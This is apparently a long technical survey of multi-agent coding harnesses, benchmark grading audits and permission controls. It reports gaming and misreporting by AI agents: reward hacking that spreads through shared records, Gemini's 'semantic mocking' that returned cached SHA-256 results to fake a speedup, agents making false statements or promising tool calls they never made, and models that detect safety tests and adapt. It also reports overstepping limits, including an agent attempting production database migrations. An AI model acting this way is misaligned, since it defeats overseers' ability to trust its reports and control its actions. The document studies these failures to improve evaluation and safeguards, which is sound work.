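*SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap between what an agent believes about a project and the project's true state. Let S_k be the true state at time T_k and B_k the agent's belief. Suppose an agent starts work with a correct belief, and a collaborator changes the code while the agent is working. If the agent doesn't learn of the change, then B_k ≠ S_k, and work based on B_k may fail. The agent has recovered when B_n = S_n at some later time T_n.

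Nobody can read B_k directly, so Guo and colleagues measure whether an agent can repair the consequences. They took functions from 21 Python projects, searched each one's Git history for an older version that made the project's tests fail, and put that version into the otherwise current project. In half of the evaluation tasks, the outdated function is in the test code, and in the other half it is in code that the test imports.

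The agent has 30 turns to fix the problem. On each turn it can explore the project, propose a solution, or ask a simulated colleague, a model that has the full history and the correct answer. The repair counts only if the tests run without errors and give the same results as the up-to-date version.

The researchers collected 24,332 such cases and tested seven models on 300 of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, repairing 28.2% alone and 33.7% with the colleague available. GPT-4o's repair rate rose from 4% to 8%. These models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

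The models asked for help on fewer than 5% of their turns, which Guo and colleagues interpret as low willingness to collaborate. I read less into this figure, because an agent that asks one good question in a 20-turn repair also has a rate of 5%. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 86.3% of cases when given complete instructions for the repair, compared with about 4% when it worked alone. The model could therefore carry out a known repair, but it might not have found the repair if it had known only what had changed.

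In all these tasks, the agent can tell from a failing test that something is wrong, but a team can also produce an incorrect program that passes all its tests.

### A clean merge that breaks a program

Suppose a drone's software has a function `altitude()` that returns metres. Agent A changes it to return feet and converts its three existing callers. Agent B started from the earlier version and is writing a new file with a low-altitude warning:

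`if altitude() < 100: warn()`

B means 100 metres. The agents have changed different files, so Git merges their work without reporting a conflict. When the drone is at 50 metres, `altitude()` now returns 164, and there is no warning until the drone drops below 100 feet, or about 30 metres.

The tests can all pass. A's tests confirm that the function returns feet. B's test replaces `altitude()` with a stand-in that returns 50, so it never calls the real function. A type checker finds nothing either, because the function returns a number in both versions.

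Fu and colleagues propose that each action by an agent declare what it reads, writes and assumes, which versions it depends on, which checks it must pass, and how to handle a conflict. The two agents' declarations might look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | `altitude()`, version 7; a search for its callers | `altitude()`, version 7 |
| Writes | `altitude()`, version 8; three callers | new file `warning.py` |
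| Assumes | the search found every caller | `altitude()` returns metres |
| Check after merging | tests of every caller | warning appears at a true height of 50 metres |
| If there is a conflict | search again | revise the new caller |

If A finishes first, the harness detects that B relied on version 7 while the project is now at version 8, and it holds back B's merge. Comparing only their writes would have missed this conflict, because the two agents wrote to different files. B's stated assumption shows what needs revising.

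If B finishes first, its work is correct when it is merged, and A's work is out of date. None of the files A read has changed, but a new search would find a fourth caller. The harness must therefore repeat A's search as well as compare file versions. Database researchers use the term "phantom" for a new entry that appears when a search is repeated.

This method depends on the agents recognising their own assumptions. If B never declared "metres", the harness could detect that B's information was old but not why that mattered. A simpler safeguard for units is to give metres and feet separate types in the program, so that a type checker would reject the merged code whatever the agents declared.

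### Systems that track what agents read

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Several agents share the job of removing an old argument from a component. One deletes an attribute that another agent's debugging code still needs. The second agent correctly starts after the first has finished, but the plan doesn't mention this dependency, and the error appears only in the final tests. Two agents also edit the same test file, and the merge hides one agent's test setup. The affected tests still pass but don't check what they should.

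The researchers ran this task in three ways, five times each. Running the subtasks one after another worked. Running them in parallel, in the order the plan required, took about 40% less time but introduced errors. The researchers then had the planning model look for the dependencies missing from the failed plan. The revised plan worked, ran 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one, and used a similar number of tokens. The experiment shows that knowing the dependencies helps, but the planner needed a failed run to find them, so it doesn't show that a harness can find them in advance. Mraz and colleagues propose recording everything an agent reads or changes as its "footprint", but they have not yet built a harness that does this.

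*S-Bus* (2026) implements part of the idea. It numbers the versions of each shared item and logs which items it has delivered to each agent, so the agents don't have to declare those reads. Its guarantee does not cover phantoms or differences in meaning, so it could catch B's outdated copy of `altitude()` but not A's outdated search.

Version checks can also be too strict. If A had only corrected a comment in `altitude()`, B's copy would be out of date but B's work would still be right. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares three conditions a harness could check before it accepts a change: that nothing in the shared state has changed, that nothing the agent read has changed, or that a specific condition still holds. For B, that condition would be that `altitude()` returns metres. Checking it would cause the fewest needless rejections, but someone has to write the condition.

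*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system, which relies on the agents' models to judge whether a change matters. The paper starts with a failure measured on Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. One agent was replacing a faulty container image wherever it was in use. Before it finished, a second agent copied the faulty image into a new test deployment. Both agents reported success, but the new deployment still had the faulty image. The agents had changed different objects, so giving each agent its own set of objects to write to would not have prevented the failure.

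Databases have two standard ways to prevent such errors. Locks make other users wait, and abort-and-retry discards any work based on old data. Both suit operations that take milliseconds, but an agent may hold a lock for many minutes or lose many minutes of work when it retries.

CoAgent instead ranks the agents at the start and lets them all run at once. Every tool declares which objects it reads and writes and, where possible, includes a script to undo its effects. If a higher-ranked agent changes something a lower-ranked agent has already read, the harness notifies the lower-ranked agent, which repairs only the affected work. If two changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, the harness undoes the one that came too early and reapplies it after the other. Emails and payments can't be undone, so they wait until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

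In the drone example, if A ranks above B, CoAgent notifies B of the new version and B can change its threshold to 328 feet. If B ranks above A, CoAgent keeps showing B the old version in metres, even after A's change. CoAgent then notifies A of the new caller, provided A's search tool declared that it reads the folder it searched.

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten workloads in which agents compete for the same objects:

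| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents wait for each other |
| Abort and retry | 0.93× | 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15 times the tokens; correctness within 5% of one agent at a time |

Without coordination, the agents were fast, but only 13% of trials passed. That figure applies to workloads full of conflicts and would be too low for ordinary parallel work.

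The paper also sketches a proof that the result matches what the agents would have produced if they had run one after another. The proof assumes that the tools' declarations are accurate and that a notified agent correctly judges what it has to repair. In 5% of trials with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent misjudged whether a notification was relevant. Like Tether's proofs about file labels, the guarantee depends on a step that researchers can test but have not proved.

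### Two agents against one

These experiments compare agents working at the same time with agents taking turns. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines the more basic question of whether to divide a programming task among agents at all, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two new features that are compatible but affect overlapping code. In the team condition, two agents work in separate containers, each building one feature, and can message each other at any time. The benchmark then merges their code and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

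Teams did worse than single agents with nearly every model. With GPT-5 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, two agents completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent. Averaged over all five models, the team's success rate was 30% lower. The average drop is smaller because it includes two Qwen models that did poorly even alone, so their success rates had less room to fall.

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. The agents avoided editing the same lines but still produced programs that failed, as in the drone example. Many messages were vague or came too late. Agents also failed to follow through on commitments in their messages, and some overwrote a partner's changes, assuming the two versions would merge.

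The tasks favoured the single agent. They were based on changes of fewer than 200 lines in at most two files, which one agent can easily keep in its context. The researchers also picked features that overlap. Each team member saw the description of only one feature while the solo agent saw both, so the experiment divided the information as well as the work. The results are a good reason not to split small, closely connected jobs between agents that can't see each other's code. They don't show how teams would do on projects too large for one context window, or how newer models would do.

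### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project of that larger kind at Anthropic. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000 in total. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. Willison (2026) dates the account to 5 February and reports that Chris Lattner, creator of the compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed by the code.

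The agents had no manager and no way to exchange messages. Each worked on its own copy of a Git repository. To claim a task, an agent added a text file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second agent to pick a different one. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and removed its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

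This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, which is one large task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and further runs could narrow it down. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also needed a way to find such pairs.

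A claim on a task prevents duplicated effort but doesn't record which code an agent relies on, so the project depended on its tests to catch the resulting errors. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and their output, and concluded that the tests had to be nearly perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. The agents also often rewrote functions that already existed, so one agent was assigned to merge duplicates.

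The compiler calls GCC for one part of booting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it compiles run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are off. Nobody gave a single agent the same budget, so it is unclear how much the other 15 agents contributed. The model also mattered, because Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a working compiler that couldn't build any large project.

The project began with extensive test suites and had a trusted compiler to compare against. A team building a new product usually has neither of these advantages.

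### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Shared records help agents build on each other's work, but they can also spread bad methods. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. After 57 minutes they had solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the method for exploiting it spread through the team's shared library. Within 27 minutes, the team had "solved" the other 34. According to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported it.

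A single run can't show which feature of the shared library made the cheating spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied such features one at a time in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its visible tests, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for exactly that input.

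Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams with a shared record of submitted code, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions rather than from teamwork. The sentence said that the harness would accept code that passed the visible tests. Vaid gave it to agents working alone, and 30 of 68 cheated. After Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated.

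Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The table shows how the cheating rate changed with what the agents saw. Its rows come from several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| A cheat marked "accepted", with the sentence | 96% |
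| The same, without the mark | 88% |
| The same, with the mark but without the sentence | 81% |
| The cheat with neither the mark nor the sentence | 64% |
| The cheat marked "accepted", with a line stating that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| The cheat after review by an AI, which rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

Vaid emphasises that acceptance works as permission, and the differences between the rows support this. But 64% of agents copied a cheat that carried no sign of approval. The record also showed them how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. Even when the reviewer was an AI that approved only one of 172 cheats, a third of the agents who saw the code afterwards still cheated. A reviewer may therefore judge code correctly and still fail to stop a cheat from spreading, if other agents can still read the rejected code.

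Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents were given a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so a new context removed most of the effect.

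Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and none of the code was marked as accepted. In the first round after the cheat, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early and appeared in the team chat. After a chat warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no mark, but 82% did when the harness had already accepted it. A warning note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

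Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With GPT-5.6 Terra, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, which Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Every problem in these experiments was impossible to solve without cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. So the percentages don't show how often teams cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are correct. The comparisons between conditions are much stronger evidence, because agents saw the same code and only the surrounding text changed.

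Vaid recommends that a harness mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In many shared records, "accepted" means only that the work passed the visible tests, so this rule would stop the harness from accepting code written to fool them. Agents also copy cheats that are unmarked or rejected, so it would probably help to move rejected code out of the shared record and into a separate log for auditors. Vaid lists this as a question for future research. However, it would also hide honest failures, which are useful to other agents. Carlini's agents, for example, often kept notes on approaches that hadn't worked.

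If an audit later rejects code that had been accepted, the harness also has to find the agents that have already copied it. A log of what each agent read, like the one *S-Bus* keeps to detect outdated information, would show which agents' work to check again.

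## Audits of how agent success is scored

Vaid deliberately put a faulty test into every problem. Benchmarks also contain accidental errors of this kind, and several teams have reviewed tasks and trajectories to find them.

A passing score can mislead in several ways. The tests may cover only part of the task. The agent may have recalled the answer from its training data or found a copy left in the project's history. It may also have reached the right final state by breaking the rules. A failing score can also mislead if the grader rejects correct work.

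### How a grader's errors change a score

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and gets 600 right. The grader passes 98% of the right attempts and 20% of the wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 588 | 80 | 668 |
| Failed | 12 | 320 | 332 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The agent scores 66.8% instead of 60%, and 80 of its 668 passes, about 12%, are wrong. In general, let p be the share of attempts that are right, s the share of right attempts that pass, and f the share of wrong attempts that pass. The score is

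q = s·p + f·(1 − p),

and the share of passes that are wrong is f·(1 − p)/q.

The share of passes that are wrong depends on the agent as well as the grader. With the same grader, 2% of passes are wrong for an agent that is right 90% of the time, and 45% are wrong for an agent that is right 20% of the time. A pass is therefore least trustworthy on tasks that agents usually get wrong.

Grader errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. Each point of real improvement raises the score by s − f, or 0.78 points, so a true lead of ten points shows up as 7.8. This assumes that the grader passes the same share of each agent's wrong attempts. If one agent is better at producing wrong work that passes, so that f rises to 40%, its score goes from 66.8% to 74.8% even though it gets no more attempts right.

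### SWE-bench Verified: strict tests and leaked answers

OpenAI based its decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on two investigations. In the first, engineers reviewed the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

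In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs. The problem description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

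The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. About 82 of those problems were faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of the faulty problems could be solved without inside knowledge, an agent without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

The second investigation was about tasks leaking into models' training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original fix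 or exact wording from the description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many tasks had leaked, so it is unclear how much the leaks raise scores, or whether they raise them more than the strict tests lower them.

Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified to compare harnesses, as Liu and Han did. Even when every harness runs the same model, leaks can make the harnesses look more alike than they would on new problems, because a model that has memorized a repair will probably succeed in almost any harness. This may be partly why some of the differences that Liu and Han found were small.

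### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

An audit of problems that a model fails is good at finding tests that are too strict, but it will miss many that are too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) mainly examines patches that passed. Four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five models. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

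Maintainers can disagree about good work, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24.2 points lower on average than their scores from the benchmark's grader (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

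Only some of the rejected patches were false acceptances by the grader, meaning that they failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which may not matter to a user who only needs the bug fixed. The agents also had a single attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date.

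The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of the problems. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that most of the problems it audited had faulty tests. Many of these patches were probably wrong and would have failed sound tests too, which may explain part of the difference. METR's sample also came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

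### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In eight months, the share of its 731 public tasks that the best models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents then investigated each one in its original repository, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, and the filter relied partly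 on records of failed attempts, which can miss tests that pass too easily.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A harness can prevent this kind of leak by removing later commits from the container before the agent starts, but it can't prevent leaks through training data.

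### CORE-Bench: a harness effect and a grader effect

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its developers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Carlini, who later ran the C compiler project, told them that the model did far better in Claude Code and that some of the grading was wrong. The developers confirmed both points in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

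| Setting | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| The developers' own harness, CORE-Agent | 42% |
| Claude Code | 78% |
| Claude Code, with grading errors corrected | 95% |

The harness made a difference of 36 points, and the grading made a difference of 17. To set the correct answers, the developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any number within a 95% prediction interval. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other questions were ambiguous. The developers marked Opus's answers on eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online.

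These errors were harder to notice when the benchmark was new, partly because the best agents scored only about 20%. Wrongly rejecting correct answers lowers an agent's score more when the agent can solve more tasks. If a grader does this on 17% of tasks, an agent able to solve 20% of all tasks would lose about three points, but one able to solve 95% would lose about 16.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 44% in CORE-Agent to 62% in Claude Code, but Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in CORE-Agent. The developers suspect that Anthropic's newer models are tuned to Claude Code, though they didn't test this. They reported corrections only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so its corrected score is not directly comparable with the others. All the corrections were to rejected answers, and reviewing rejected answers can only raise a score. The developers considered CORE-Bench solved and planned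 to move on to a private set of papers.

### The right result by forbidden steps

A grader that checks only the final state can't detect how the agent got there. If an airline's rules require an agent to get the customer's confirmation before cancelling a booking, an agent that cancels without asking leaves the database in the same state as one that asks first.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, rescored three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with four runs per task. They counted a success as clean only if the agent also met six conditions: it followed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They used GPT-5 as the judge.

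| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes contained at least one violation. On retail tasks, Mistral succeeded more often than Kimi, but less often when runs with violations were excluded. Excluding those runs lowered consistency even more than it lowered success rates. GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without any violations on only 24%.

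Most of these violations were things the agent said. In the airline successes, actions against policy made up 24% to 35% of each model's violations. Many of the others were false statements, such as a misquoted rule or invented flight details. GPT-5 also repeatedly promised to take an action the customer had confirmed, then never made the tool call. The study's pass condition treats every violation as equally serious. Misstating a rule to a customer can do real harm, but a company would probably want to count it separately from an unauthorised refund.

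The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, so false alarms were rare. But this check can't show how many violations the judge missed, or whether GPT-5 was more lenient with its own runs.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on which rules are checked. It found a violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. But of the 723 violations it counted across a larger set of runs, 449 were messages that combined text for the user with a tool call. The benchmark's instructions forbid this, but it often makes no difference to the result.

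τ²-bench remains in use. Zhang, Xu and Chen used it for the release check that withheld 17% of correct results. They judged correctness by the outcome, not by whether the agent had followed every rule. Some of the results that their check seemed to withhold by mistake may therefore have contained violations that a company would want to catch.

### Scoring the work as well as the result

Cao and colleagues needed a model to judge conversations, but on tasks with a numerical score, a program can evaluate the process from the logs alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Final Scores* for seven models on 36 long tasks, such as making a program faster or improving a machine-learning model. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor solution, which the agent has between two and 12 hours to improve. A program then scores the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting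 point and an expert's solution.

They also calculated three process scores from the versions that the agent saved along the way:

- **Solution framing** measures how good the agent's best version is in the early, middle and late parts of the run, so it rewards finding a good approach quickly.
- **Execution** measures how reliably new versions run and give correct output, with a deduction for build errors.
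- **Feedback control** measures how much of the best score survives to the end, and how well the agent recovers when a change makes things worse.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar results but worked very differently:

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
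| Recovery after a setback | 61% | 32% |
| Versions evaluated per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |

Gemini scored higher for feedback control, but it had few setbacks because it evaluated few versions, and it recovered poorly from those it had. A process score that combines several things in one number can hide as much as a final score.

All seven models ran in Claude Code. The researchers then tested three of them in three harnesses: Claude Code, the harness from the model's own company, and OpenCode. (For Claude Opus 4.7, the first two are the same.) A model's best result out of three runs changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and its average result changed slightly more. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.014 to 0.019 higher in the other two harnesses than in Claude Code, and Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.046 to 0.055 higher. The models ranked the same in every setting.

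Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that the harness mainly affects how consistently a model performs at its best. Kimi's results support this, but GPT's gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. All three settings used finished products, so the small differences are in line with those that Liu and Han found.

The researchers also caught a model exploiting the grader. They had each model write down lessons from one task and use them on others. Gemini's lessons included a trick it called "semantic mocking". A later task was to speed up SHA-256, a function that computes a fingerprint of a piece of data. Gemini calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy when the timing began. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, although the function was no faster.

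One such exploit can change an experiment's conclusion. Across 19 tasks, the lessons appeared to raise Gemini's best scores by an average of 0.003. Without the exploit's false gain, the scores would have fallen by an average of about 0.03.

### Six measures of a harness

Even a detailed account of an agent's work doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Fu and colleagues propose six kinds of measurement for the harness itself, but their survey doesn't calculate any of them. The table gives one possible way to calculate each.

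| Measure | Possible calculation | Studies that report something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | tokens, tool calls or time over all runs, divided by the number of successes | Cao and colleagues and Li, Yang and colleagues report resources per run or task |
| Strength of checks | share of wrong results that the harness accepts | Zhang, Xu and Chen |
| Recovery | share of lost progress that the agent regains after a failure | Li, Yang and colleagues |
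| Consistency of state | share of the agent's statements about files, data and actions that match the logs | Cao and colleagues, in part |
| Compliance with permissions | share of forbidden requests that the harness stops | Cao and colleagues report how often agents follow policy |
| Replayability | share of runs that an auditor can reconstruct from the logs | none of the studies above |

Efficiency is the easiest to measure, but it depends on what counts as a success. In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-5 used about 71,000 tokens per run and Mistral used about 89,000, or 25% more. Dividing by the success rates gives 90,000 tokens per success for GPT-5 and 131,000 for Mistral. Counting only clean successes raises these figures to 123,000 and 558,000.

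To measure how strong a check is, researchers need a more reliable standard of correctness than the check itself. The release check of Zhang, Xu and Chen accepted 35% of the results that τ²-bench's hidden grader marked wrong. Any mistakes by the grader would affect this figure. Fu and colleagues also suggest reporting test coverage and the variety of checks, which can be measured without knowing the right answer.

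The basic measure of recovery is the share of a lost score that an agent regains. If a change lowers an agent's score from 0.60 to 0.40 and later work raises it to 0.55, the agent has regained 75% of the loss. Li, Yang and colleagues also deduct points for slow recoveries, and the models they tested averaged between 32% and 71%. Since some models had far more setbacks than others, a fairer test would cause the same failures for every agent, for example by making a tool return an error at a fixed point.

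These studies measure only part of state consistency. Cao and colleagues checked whether agents had done what they told the customer they had done. GPT-5's claims matched its actions in 99% of retail runs, and Mistral's did in 79% of airline runs. This check would not detect an outdated memory file or a plan based on old code. Guo and colleagues' repair tests come closer to detecting such problems, but they cover only one kind of outdated belief.

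The agents in Cao and colleagues' study followed policy in 36% to 91% of runs, depending on the model and the domain. These figures mostly describe the models, because the agents received the policy as text. A measure of the harness would compare the forbidden actions that the model requests with those that the harness executes. If a model requests 50 forbidden actions and the harness executes three, it has stopped 94% of them. A full report would also include the allowed actions that the harness blocked.

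These studies report figures for all of the six except replayability, although the studies by Cao and colleagues and by Li, Yang and colleagues both depend on detailed logs. An auditor could test replayability by feeding the recorded responses to the harness in a fresh container and comparing the final files with the originals. OpenHands's event log would be a practical place to start.

### When tasks get too long or too open to grade

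A benchmark can also fail because agents become too capable for it. METR's time-horizon estimates need tasks that the model often fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. With few longer tasks, the estimates for strong models become very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours.

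METR updated its measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new measurements include much longer tasks and some that no program can grade. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers but were weaker where the work required judgement. Models also designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

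METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. This agrees with the maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench patches. A high score on checkable tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will do on work that only a person can judge.

Users may also want to know whether an agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR says measuring this would take many more tasks. An agent would need about 300 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. The grader would also have to be extremely accurate. If an agent were right in 990 of 1,000 attempts, the invented grader from the first table would record about 28 failures, and 20 of those would be correct work.

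### Models that suspect a test

Even an accurate grader scores only how an agent behaves during a test, and models often detect signs that they are being tested. Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal the test, and the model may then behave as the evaluators seem to expect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports a similar concern at OpenAI.

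A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of ability. The suspicion doesn't enable it to fix a bug that it couldn't otherwise fix, but may lead it to follow a rule that it would otherwise break. A violation during a test is therefore still strong evidence that the agent can misbehave, while a clean record is weaker evidence that it won't. If the agents in τ-bench suspected that their customers were simulated, they may have followed policy more often than they would with real customers.

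## Human approval of risky actions in usage data and incident reports

Outside a benchmark, an agent's mistake can delete someone's files or send a real payment. Harnesses therefore limit in advance what an agent can do. They also have approval gates, which pause a run until a person or an automatic reviewer allows the next action.

### Permission tiers

Codex has three main tiers, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*:

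| Tier | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | read files and answer questions | edit files, run commands, use the network |
| Workspace write | also edit files and run commands in the project folder | edit files elsewhere, use the network |
| Full access | anything the user's account can do, including using networks, credentials and deployment tools | not applicable, because Codex never stops for approval |

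Two settings combine to produce these tiers. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask for permission to exceed those limits. In a read-only sandbox, an attempted edit prompts the user if approvals are on and fails without a prompt if they are off.

Codex recommends the middle tier for folders under version control, where a user can undo an edit, and read-only for other folders. Its cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work.

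Claude Code's default was originally stricter. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, it could read files freely but needed approval to edit files or run commands, except for a few safe commands such as `cat`, which prints a file.

### The same command in two places

Suppose an agent runs `npm run migrate`, which changes the structure of a project's database. In a throwaway container with a test database, at worst someone has to create a new container, but in a shell connected to the live database, the command could destroy customer records. You can't tell from the command which database it will change, because the database's address is in an environment variable. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from Anthropic's internal log in which an agent attempted migrations on a production database.

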